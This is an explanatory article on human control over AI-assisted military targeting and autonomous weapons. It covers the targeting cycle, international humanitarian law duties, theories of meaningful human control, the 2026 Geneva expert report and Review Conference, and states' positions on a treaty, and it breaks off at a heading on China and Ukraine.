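# Human control over military AI targeting decisions and the bodies that oversee them

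## What does human control over a targeting decision mean?

Human control over targeting is the power of people to determine whether, where and against what an armed force uses its weapons. This control is rarely in question with a rifle, which does nothing until someone aims and fires it. Two kinds of technology have made it a subject of dispute among governments, lawyers and campaigners. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by a human operator. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who make the formal decision.

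Armed forces now use AI mostly before the moment of attack, in planning, targeting and evaluation, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in armed conflict. The person who fires may therefore have full control of the weapon but little control over the reasoning that led to the attack. Public debate, however, centred for years on autonomous weapons.

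### The targeting cycle

Armed forces break an attack into steps. They find something, identify it, select it as a target, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the result. Military manuals label these steps differently. For targets that appear at short notice, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) lists find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) adds "exploit" before "assess". A study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several public doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

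AI can enter at nearly every step:

- **Find.** Software sifts satellite images, sensor readings, social media and phone signals for things worth a closer look.
- **Identify and select.** It can flag a person because that person's daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion, and then rank the names or places it has flagged.
- **Approve.** It can estimate civilian harm or suggest a munition. One American startup has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war.
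- **Attack.** Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Autonomous weapons also belong at this step.
- **Assess.** Image analysis can help to judge the damage afterwards.

Blanchard and Bruun think that AI support for the overarching goals of a campaign is still more of an aspiration than a fact.

Autonomous weapons therefore occupy a narrow part of the targeting cycle, while decision support is used in most of it. A person who launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance what type of target to attack, such as a type of radar, and the weapon selects the specific target. A person who uses decision support decides on the specific target, but relies on information that software has already filtered. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it will attack unless something prevents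 it. The same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

Engineers and officers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person authorises that attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes once the weapon is running. These labels are useful, but they don't specify how much time or information the person has. A supervisor is on the loop whether they have four seconds or ten minutes to veto an attack, and an officer who approves a target without knowing why the software chose it is still in the loop.

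### The duties the law places on people

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, imposes three duties on every attack. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, draws them from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* requires the parties to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct operations only against the latter. *Proportionality* permits some civilian harm from an attack on a lawful target, but forbids the attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Precautions* requires an attacker to take steps beforehand to comply with the other two duties.

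Article 57 of the protocol lists the precautions. Forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, a term that covers troop movements as well as attacks. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive harm. The attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The attacker must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

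The word "feasible" leaves room for error. Quéguiner reads the duty to verify as requiring the most effective means reasonably available, and more information in case of doubt, but not certainty. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. His example is Iraq in 2003, where American forces reportedly struck buildings on evidence that some senior figure was inside, without firm knowledge of who it was. They relied partly on satellite phone intercepts, and a phone may have passed to someone else. "Where's Daddy?" reportedly speeds up a similar inference.

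Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, as a speaker with an Israeli military background noted in a personal capacity at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021). Both still have duties of precaution under customary law, the unwritten law that grows from state practice, though states disagree about the exact scope of those duties.

Article 57 places its duties on people, and few governments dispute this. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but says that a human must determine whether an attack is lawful and be accountable for that decision. Even the United States, which denies that IHL separately requires human control, has objected to diplomatic language about weapons "applying" proportionality, arguing that the weapon's user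 must comply with the rule.

The harder question is whether a person can meet the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage by relying on a machine to do it. In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence concluded that it would be "entirely legal" for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors if the controlling system had appropriately assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, called this naïve. The group argued that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so the rule requires a moral judgement by someone free to choose otherwise. There is also a more practical difficulty, because military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which can change while a weapon is in the air.

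### Direct control and control of effects

Much of the international debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, drafts texts on what the UN calls lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In the group's *Rolling text* (December 2025), delegates provisionally agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". They also wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed, a phrase replaced in September 2026 by "control and human judgement".

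Delegations to the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met online in May 2025 to discuss what human control consists of. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked them whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can exercise control earlier and less directly. Varella (2025) recorded their answers for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*.

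*Direct control* means that a person commands the weapon during the attack, or at least watches it and can call it off. *Control of effects* means that people set limits beforehand, tight enough that they have foreseen anything the weapon does within them and judged it lawful. The ICRC took the second view at the meeting, saying that a person need not have direct physical control at all times but must keep control over the weapon's effects. States disagreed over how far this goes.

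The December 2025 draft lists four limits. A limit on *target type* confines the weapon to things it can recognise and may lawfully hit; the ICRC would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as a warship, since a lorry may be military or civilian. Limits on *area* and *duration* restrict what can enter the weapon's path. A forecast that a stretch of desert will stay empty may hold for an hour but not for a week. A limit on the *number of attacks* caps the damage from an error that the weapon would otherwise repeat.

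All four serve one legal purpose. As Blanchard and Bruun explain, the user of an autonomous weapon assesses distinction and proportionality before activating it, and that assessment must remain valid until the attack ends. The user has to predict more when the weapon searches for longer or over a wider area.

At the May 2025 meeting, Human Rights Watch doubted that prediction is enough. It argued that the proportionality test applies to a specific attack in changing surroundings, so a person should make the judgement at the time of that attack. It said direct control is not automatically enough either, because the usefulness of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to use it. The duty in Article 57 to cancel an attack gives the objection some legal weight. Once a weapon has flown beyond radio contact, nobody who learns of a change on the ground can act on it. Limits set in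 advance can make such a change unlikely, but they do not enable anyone to respond if it happens. The ICRC's own proposals partly address this problem. They would keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present and require, to the maximum extent feasible, that a user can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

### "Meaningful" human control

The best-known name for the standard dates from the spring of 2013. In March a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise and found it too thin. Someone always sets some parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a bare promise of human control excludes almost nothing. The group asked instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and listed what that requires at a minimum:

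- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know the area of the attack, why anyone or anything has suggested a specific object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, at once and later.
- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

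The words "individual attacks" matter here because, in Article 36's view, one attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. The group's concern also covered existing weapons. In *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), its statement for the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, it noted that some weapons in service already make the final choice of target.

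The phrase spread quickly. That same year Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. But as others took up the phrase, they dropped its ending, which had specified what people should control. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that speakers could now mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A government might meet the loosest of these standards by testing a weapon well, even if nobody considers the individual attacks it makes. Article 36 has since extended its argument to decision support. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*,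 called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place.

None of this settled what "meaningful" means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered a theory. They first argue that a person's presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They then draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop the mechanism from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can mean that it is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and its operators together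 as the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The condition comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, the system would register children at the target if they were present, and would not if they were absent. A good record so far cannot establish this. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it was relying on the snow behind most of the wolves and would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon that has hit only tanks may likewise have been responding to something that happened to accompany tanks.

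The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do in the world and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it. The same person must have both kinds of understanding, so the condition can go unmet even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, the programmers may know exactly how the weapon fails but assume that the commander alone is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

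Some scholars insist on a human decision close to each attack, while others think that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps enough control without one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can exercise control some time before an attack, which favours control of effects. But they doubt that existing procedures secure this control, because a commander would have to understand the weapon's range, software, weaknesses and likely behaviour on the particular terrain. They also separate control from lawfulness, since a commander who knowingly sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town is guilty of an unlawful attack even though he is in control of the weapon.

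As its authors admit, the account does not specify whose reasons the system should track or how reliably it should track them. This makes it more useful for showing that control has failed than for confirming that control exists. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to make the framework easier for designers to apply.

### One missile launcher, three decisions

Suppose an enemy unit keeps a mobile missile launcher near a village. An air-defence battery protects a base from the launcher's missiles. A loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, searches for the launcher. At headquarters, software lists a warehouse in the village as the launcher's depot, and an officer approves the strike.

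| Case | Who settles what counts as a target, and when | Who picks the particular target | Last chance for a person to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, manual mode | Designers and commander, before the engagement | The system proposes; the operator decides to fire | Before each launch |
| Battery, automatic mode | Designers and commander, before the engagement | The system | Seconds, if the operator is watching |
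| Loitering munition | Designers, then the commander who sets profile, area and time before launch | The munition, over the search area | At launch, or up to the dive if a radio link holds |
| Software target list | Developers and analysts, perhaps months earlier | The software proposes; the officer approves | At approval, or later if fresh information arrives |

Blanchard and Bruun use the American Patriot missile system to show that a single machine can be either an autonomous weapon or a decision support system, depending on a setting. In automatic mode, the human decides only whether to switch that mode on. Humans still have a fair chance of controlling the effects, because the battery guards a known place against objects that fly in a characteristic way, and few civilians are likely to be in the sky above it. That chance is smaller when friendly aircraft or airliners share the airspace,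 so the commander who selects the mode needs to know whether they do.

With the loitering munition, the commander might allow one attack, within forty minutes, in an area of ten square kilometres, on anything that matches the launcher's profile. The commander is then relying on two predictions. The first concerns tracking, meaning whether the sensor responds only to launchers or to any long vehicle with something raised on its back, such as a crane lorry. The second is that the attack will still be proportionate when the munition strikes. Suppose the road was empty when the commander judged the attack lawful, but half an hour later a bus has stopped beside the launcher. An operator with a video link and enough time can call off the attack. Without the link, the only safeguard is the limits the commander set, and these permit the attack even with the bus there. In that case, the attack meets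 the requirements on Article 36's list for positive action and accountability, but nobody had the required information about this target and its surroundings.

Human control can be weak even in the warehouse case, which looks the easiest because an officer authorises an attack on one named building and could refuse. The officer did not establish that the building is a depot. That information perhaps came from an old database entry, which the software moved to the top of a list. If the depot became a clinic last year, the officer is approving an attack on a clinic because of an outdated record. Blanchard and Bruun raise a related concern about Habsora, or "Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. People formally authorise each strike, but the system is designed to recommend targets so quickly that the process could become automated in practice. The ICRC calls an officer in that position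 a "human rubber stamp".

Targets are harder to check when there are many of them. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cites media reports that describe the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, as key to the pace of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets attacked within 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by the language model Grok. The US Department of Defense has not confirmed those figures. If they are right, American forces attacked a target about every 70 seconds on average. That average does not show how many officers shared the approvals or how long each approval took. Still, to verify the warehouse, an officer would need to know when someone last looked at it and have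 time to ask for another look.

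## What did governments agree in Geneva in 2026?

Governments reached two agreements on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2026, and neither is a treaty. In September the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report listing what a future instrument could contain. In November the convention's Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years, asked experts to draw up that instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The two agreements barely address decision-support systems.

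### The September report

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on Friday 4 September, after its chair, Robert in den Bosch, "stopped the clock" and called delegates back for an evening session. He presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had met for thirty days over three years, with a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Those elements could become a treaty, a declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines.

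In den Bosch described five groups of elements. They characterise an autonomous weapon, affirm that IHL applies to it (with related prohibitions), require control and human judgement, set out ways to reduce risk during the weapon's life cycle, and address responsibility and accountability. The report also recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. In den Bosch had told delegates in March that he did not envisage including any recommendations, according to a United Nations transcript.

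Governments reached consensus on the text but did not all agree on its legal weight. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, recorded its conditions on the last afternoon. It reads "must" in the text as restating obligations that each state already has. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

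### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The characterization in paragraph 25 begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". In den Bosch called it a working characterization, and it leaves room for later changes. A drone that carries its own camera, computer and warhead is a simple example, but the parts may also be kilometres apart, with a radar on one hill and a launcher on another.

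The December 2025 draft had instead required a "functionally integrated combination", and the June 2026 draft kept the idea of functional integration, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) notes. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the change matters because the older wording covered only components that a weapon needs to work, while "operating together" is a looser test. For example, the older wording left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. In den Bosch told delegates that the new words have the same meaning and avoid a term that delegations might understand differently, but Sari doubts this.

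Sari's main worry is about networks. One sensor might detect a vehicle, a program at headquarters might classify it, and the nearest launcher might fire. An hour later, a different sensor and launcher might do the same work, so nobody can list the parts of that autonomous weapon in advance. A sensor or program might even count as a component merely because it could contribute to such an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might then have to put it through a weapons review, the legal check that the protocol requires before a new weapon enters use. Sari does not think such a broad scope is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether governments intended it.

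The next words, "is capable of", make the category depend on what a system can do rather than on its purpose. Before the group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch recorded several understandings, including that "is capable of" governs everything after it, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on what a system was designed for, or on its primary function, and had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't take a weapon out of the category by calling it a reconnaissance drone. By the same reasoning, an air-defence battery with an automatic mode remains an autonomous weapon while its crew runs it manually. Blanchard and Bruun, by contrast, classify such a battery by the mode in use.

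The system must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". A subparagraph addresses how much people can specify in advance before the system becomes an ordinary guided weapon. Under its first sentence, a system stays within the characterization if people have specified only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Its second sentence covers cases in which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have chosen the target themselves, or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that this phrase means a group those people have determined, such as a particular enemy formation. It does not mean a category from which the system chooses.

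The loitering munition described earlier is therefore an autonomous weapon, because its commander supplied the profile of a missile launcher and let the munition find one. A missile would not count as one if an officer sent it against three particular launchers that a surveillance crew had already found. During the drafting, one delegation objected to a further condition about the moment of engagement. It argued, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that the essential question was who determines the target.

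According to in den Bosch, the wording covers a weapon that can kill even when its user aims it at an object, because "is capable of" also applies to the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life". Otherwise, the phrase would seem to exclude a weapon that attacks only radars or empty vehicles. The December draft made a similar point in a separate clause.

The last phrase is "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December draft had referred to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", meaning identification, selection and engagement. The later wording does not specify what counts as intervening. A supervisor who could veto an attack but does nothing has presumably not intervened, so the wording would cover a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. It would not cover a system that cannot fire until an officer authorises the attack.

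In den Bosch's explanations are in the meeting's record, not in paragraph 25. If the paragraph ever becomes part of a treaty, lawyers could use his explanations to help interpret it, but a government that wants a narrower reading could still argue for one.

### Why the word order changed

The December draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally applies to both nouns. In "control and human judgement", it clearly applies only to "judgement".

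The draft of July 2026 still had the older order. In den Bosch reversed it in a set of additional suggestions, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the papers for the final session. Israel and the United Kingdom were among those who wanted the change, according to the transcript of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel said that it and other states had objected to the old phrase because readers might think it required ongoing human control of a running system. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that human judgement is what has to be maintained.

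Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old wording but said they could accept the new. Greece considered the accompanying text clear enough that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended adding "human" to both words.

The reversal matters less if control means control of effects, a view the ICRC repeated in this debate. The paragraph then under discussion allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". New Zealand, with the ICRC's support, wanted compliance to extend into action rather than stop once someone had determined that an attack would be lawful.

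Delegates also discussed whether people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". An operator needs this capacity when a bus stops beside the missile launcher after the munition has taken off. Singapore objected that the requirement implied constant human control, contradicting the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could meaningfully intervene when an air-defence system has only seconds to respond. This example is strong for missile defence but weaker for a munition that circles over a road for forty minutes, because an operator may have time to intervene.

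The new phrase makes it easier to argue that a technical restriction, such as a software boundary that nobody monitors during the attack, counts as control. The surrounding sentences determine whether the phrase allows this, and governments already interpret them differently. On the last day, Türkiye said those sentences should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

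The wording on which law this control must serve also changed. The December draft referred to compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Panama and Bangladesh defended a broad reference like this because other law, including human rights law, can apply in war. Israel wanted the paragraph on the use of these weapons to refer only to applicable IHL. The United States proposed wording that Canada welcomed and the United Kingdom considered consistent with the CCW's preamble. On 3 September, in den Bosch brought the text into line with the preamble. He later summarised the requirement as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict".

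### What else changed after December?

The table compares the December draft with the proposals and revisions that delegates discussed in the final week, before the last evening's negotiations.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final week of talks |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | A limit, plus a restriction to military objects | A limit, without that restriction |
| Area and duration | Limits on both | Limits on both |
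| Number of engagements | A limit | No reference in the chair's suggestions |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | Only a human can change them |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if nobody could use the weapon lawfully | Deleted on 3 September |

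The most clearly documented deletion is a paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In den Bosch explained the decision in the session on 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Some delegations, which he did not name, rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing obligations look optional. He found no acceptable verb, so he removed the paragraph, but said it might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss.

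Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore the reference to the number of engagements. The ICRC rejected the view that this reference duplicated the one to the scale of an operation.

The December draft left the system free to change mission parameters if the changes were not significant. The September revision used "material" throughout because in den Bosch considered words such as "substantially" too ambiguous. Türkiye recorded its understanding that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters a person has already authorised, including to navigate and protect itself.

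Participants also disagreed about how binding these measures should be. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional. The ICRC said that all the measures were necessary, although the details would vary, and pointed out that some of them already required only that a user *can* do something. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The December draft had also used cautious wording, introducing its list with "should".

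The requirement on understanding also changed. In December, the text required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September, In den Bosch said that understanding is difficult to ensure, and changed the wording so that states would ensure that it was possible. The report he later presented required that the weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". A state might meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if the commander has not read it.

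Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute, but did not name them. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, named the United States, Russia and their allies and accused them of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The public record doesn't show who sought every change, because in den Bosch moved the paragraphs on control into an informal session on the evening of 3 September.

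### The two rules the ICRC wanted

Before the final session began, the ICRC asked for two additions, which appear in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August.

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon designed or used to be triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The law protects not only civilians but also soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and a machine would have to recognise these soldiers from their behaviour or condition. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force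 only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A restriction of this kind appeared in the December draft but was gone by July. The ICRC did not say who asked for its removal.

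Together the rules would still allow the loitering munition to search for a missile launcher, but not for armed men or for warehouses that the enemy uses as depots. The ICRC presents both rules as additions to existing IHL, so accepting them would commit governments to more than a text that only restates current law.

Even without them, the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Switzerland described the September revision as a minimum and warned against further cuts. After the adoption, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to start negotiations.

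### The November Review Conference

The next step was for the Review Conference to decide, at a meeting planned for 16 to 20 November. The CCW makes law through protocols, each of which sets rules for one category of weapon, and its parties adopted the most recent one in 2003. The main question was whether the experts would now negotiate another. Several plans were in circulation:

- **One year.** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol before the end of that year, as described by Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.
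- **Two years.** Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. The details come from Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
- **More discussion.** Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that the group should remain a forum for discussions. The United States also preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, as Løvold reports, and both countries wanted voluntary guidelines instead of a protocol.

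On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine countries abstained. An "instrument" need not be a treaty, and the vote could not bind the Review Conference, where a single party can prevent a decision.

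The talks ran overnight and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference gave the experts a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

Press accounts differ over who prevented a treaty mandate and how much the conference achieved. The Guardian reported that Russian objections caused the talks to collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). JURIST blamed both the United States and Russia in the headline of *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presented the decision more hopefully, as a path towards an international agreement.

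The result is a clear defeat for the seven countries' proposal. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol. The new mandate is still a modest advance on the previous one, because the experts must now draw up the instrument itself rather than formulate elements of it. But it does not commit them to producing the protocol that Schialer had proposed.

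### What the text does not reach

Some of the gaps concern what happens before and after an attack. Armenia wanted the September text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and their diversion to other users, but accepted leaving this to future work. The December draft called for states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents. On 3 September, in den Bosch shortened one of the paragraphs on responsibility so that it would not interfere in states' internal matters. Neither the December draft nor his summary of the final elements mentions an outside body to check what armed forces do.

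The largest gap concerns decision-support software. The characterization in paragraph 25 covers only systems that can engage a target without an operator's intervention. Software that puts a warehouse on a target list and waits for an officer's approval cannot do that, so it falls outside the characterization whether the officer spends a day checking the warehouse or approves it after a few seconds. A side event during the final session had "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title, and Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, asked before the Review Conference what the planned instrument would mean for civilians in "algorithmic warfare".

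If the same software sends its results to a launcher that can fire without approval, however, the two together may form an autonomous weapon, and on Sari's reading the software may be one of its components. The test is what the system can do, so a force that runs such a network with the approval step switched on would probably still be covered. If the launcher cannot fire without an officer's approval, the force would not be covered, even if its officers approve every strike. The officer who authorises the strike on the warehouse still has every duty that IHL imposes on those who decide on an attack, but the Geneva text sets no minimum for the time or information that officer must have.

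## Why do states disagree about a binding treaty?

Governments disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because they disagree about what international humanitarian law already requires. They also disagree about what the weapons can do and how armed forces will use them, which evidence could in principle settle. Even if they agreed on the law and the facts, their interests would still differ, because the same rule would disadvantage some of them more than others. Delegates in Geneva usually argue about law, but their legal positions often suit what their own armed forces are building or buying.

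States explained their positions most fully in September 2026, at the GGE's last session and the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations transcribed both meetings.

### The states that want a treaty

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama want a binding instrument that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria fears that without one there will be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which would weaken the application of international law. New Zealand expects a treaty to set common standards and to last. Brazil and Ireland told the preparatory meeting that they could not accept a simple extension of the GGE's old mandate. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if states did extend the mandate.

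Many of these states were unhappy with the September report. Brazil complained that the report no longer mentioned the reliability or predictability of the weapons. Norway, which also wants negotiations, said that the final text had dropped a requirement for a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Both still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, because negotiators could restore what had been removed.

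Regional groups support negotiating a binding treaty. At the GGE's last session, Algeria, speaking for the African parties to the CCW, called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and Brazil delivered a similar statement for 47 countries. The African Group had already stressed its support for a legally binding instrument in March, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Latin American and Caribbean states had called for a treaty in a communiqué from Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, followed by the Caribbean Community in a declaration that September and West African states in Freetown in April 2024.

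These states agree less about what form the instrument should take and where to negotiate it. Switzerland wants binding law but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments, and Norway would let negotiators write guidelines as well as prohibitions. South Africa warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, because splitting them among several forums could deepen the divisions. Panama raised Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. A single country could not block such a conference, though it might still be able to block the result.

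### The states that leave the form open

Britain, France and Germany want the work to continue but have not made a treaty a condition of continuing it. France went furthest at the preparatory meeting, saying that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. It also listed what experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons and how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters. Germany asked for a "meaningful instrument" without saying what kind. Britain wanted a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the previous week's consensus, and did not ask for negotiations.

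Britain, France and Germany also work with the other states and share some of their views. France and Germany joined Singapore, which is wary of an early treaty, and Belgium, which wants one, in writing a paper on options for the next stage. In debates over wording, Britain often sided with the United States and Israel, while France agreed with Ireland and Switzerland that international humanitarian law does not always require direct control of the weapon itself.

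These governments have some reason to be cautious in a body that decides by consensus, where either the United States or Russia can block a mandate. Their caution also lets them delay committing themselves.

### The states that resist new law

Russia, the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye resist new binding law, for reasons that differ considerably.

Russia rejects a binding treaty most completely. It told the preparatory meeting that IHL already applies in full, that it had seen no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide how people control the weapons. Israel agrees that current IHL is enough for any weapon with autonomous capabilities.

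The United States said in September that the group needed to work more on how existing rules apply. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It objects to new duties but not to firm statements of duties it thinks already exist, and it sometimes wanted stronger wording than the chair had proposed. According to the United Nations transcript, when a draft measure required only that people *can* limit a weapon's effects, the American delegate called the word too weak because IHL requires them to limit those effects where necessary.

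India worries that a treaty would stigmatise new technology and hold back legitimate research. It told the preparatory meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". It would like the GGE to have enough time to continue deliberating, and to become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed elements.

Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, had already said that the group's work must not lead to a treaty. Its statement, transcribed by the United Nations, was also unusually open about an economic interest, asking that nothing in the report restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

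### China and Ukraine

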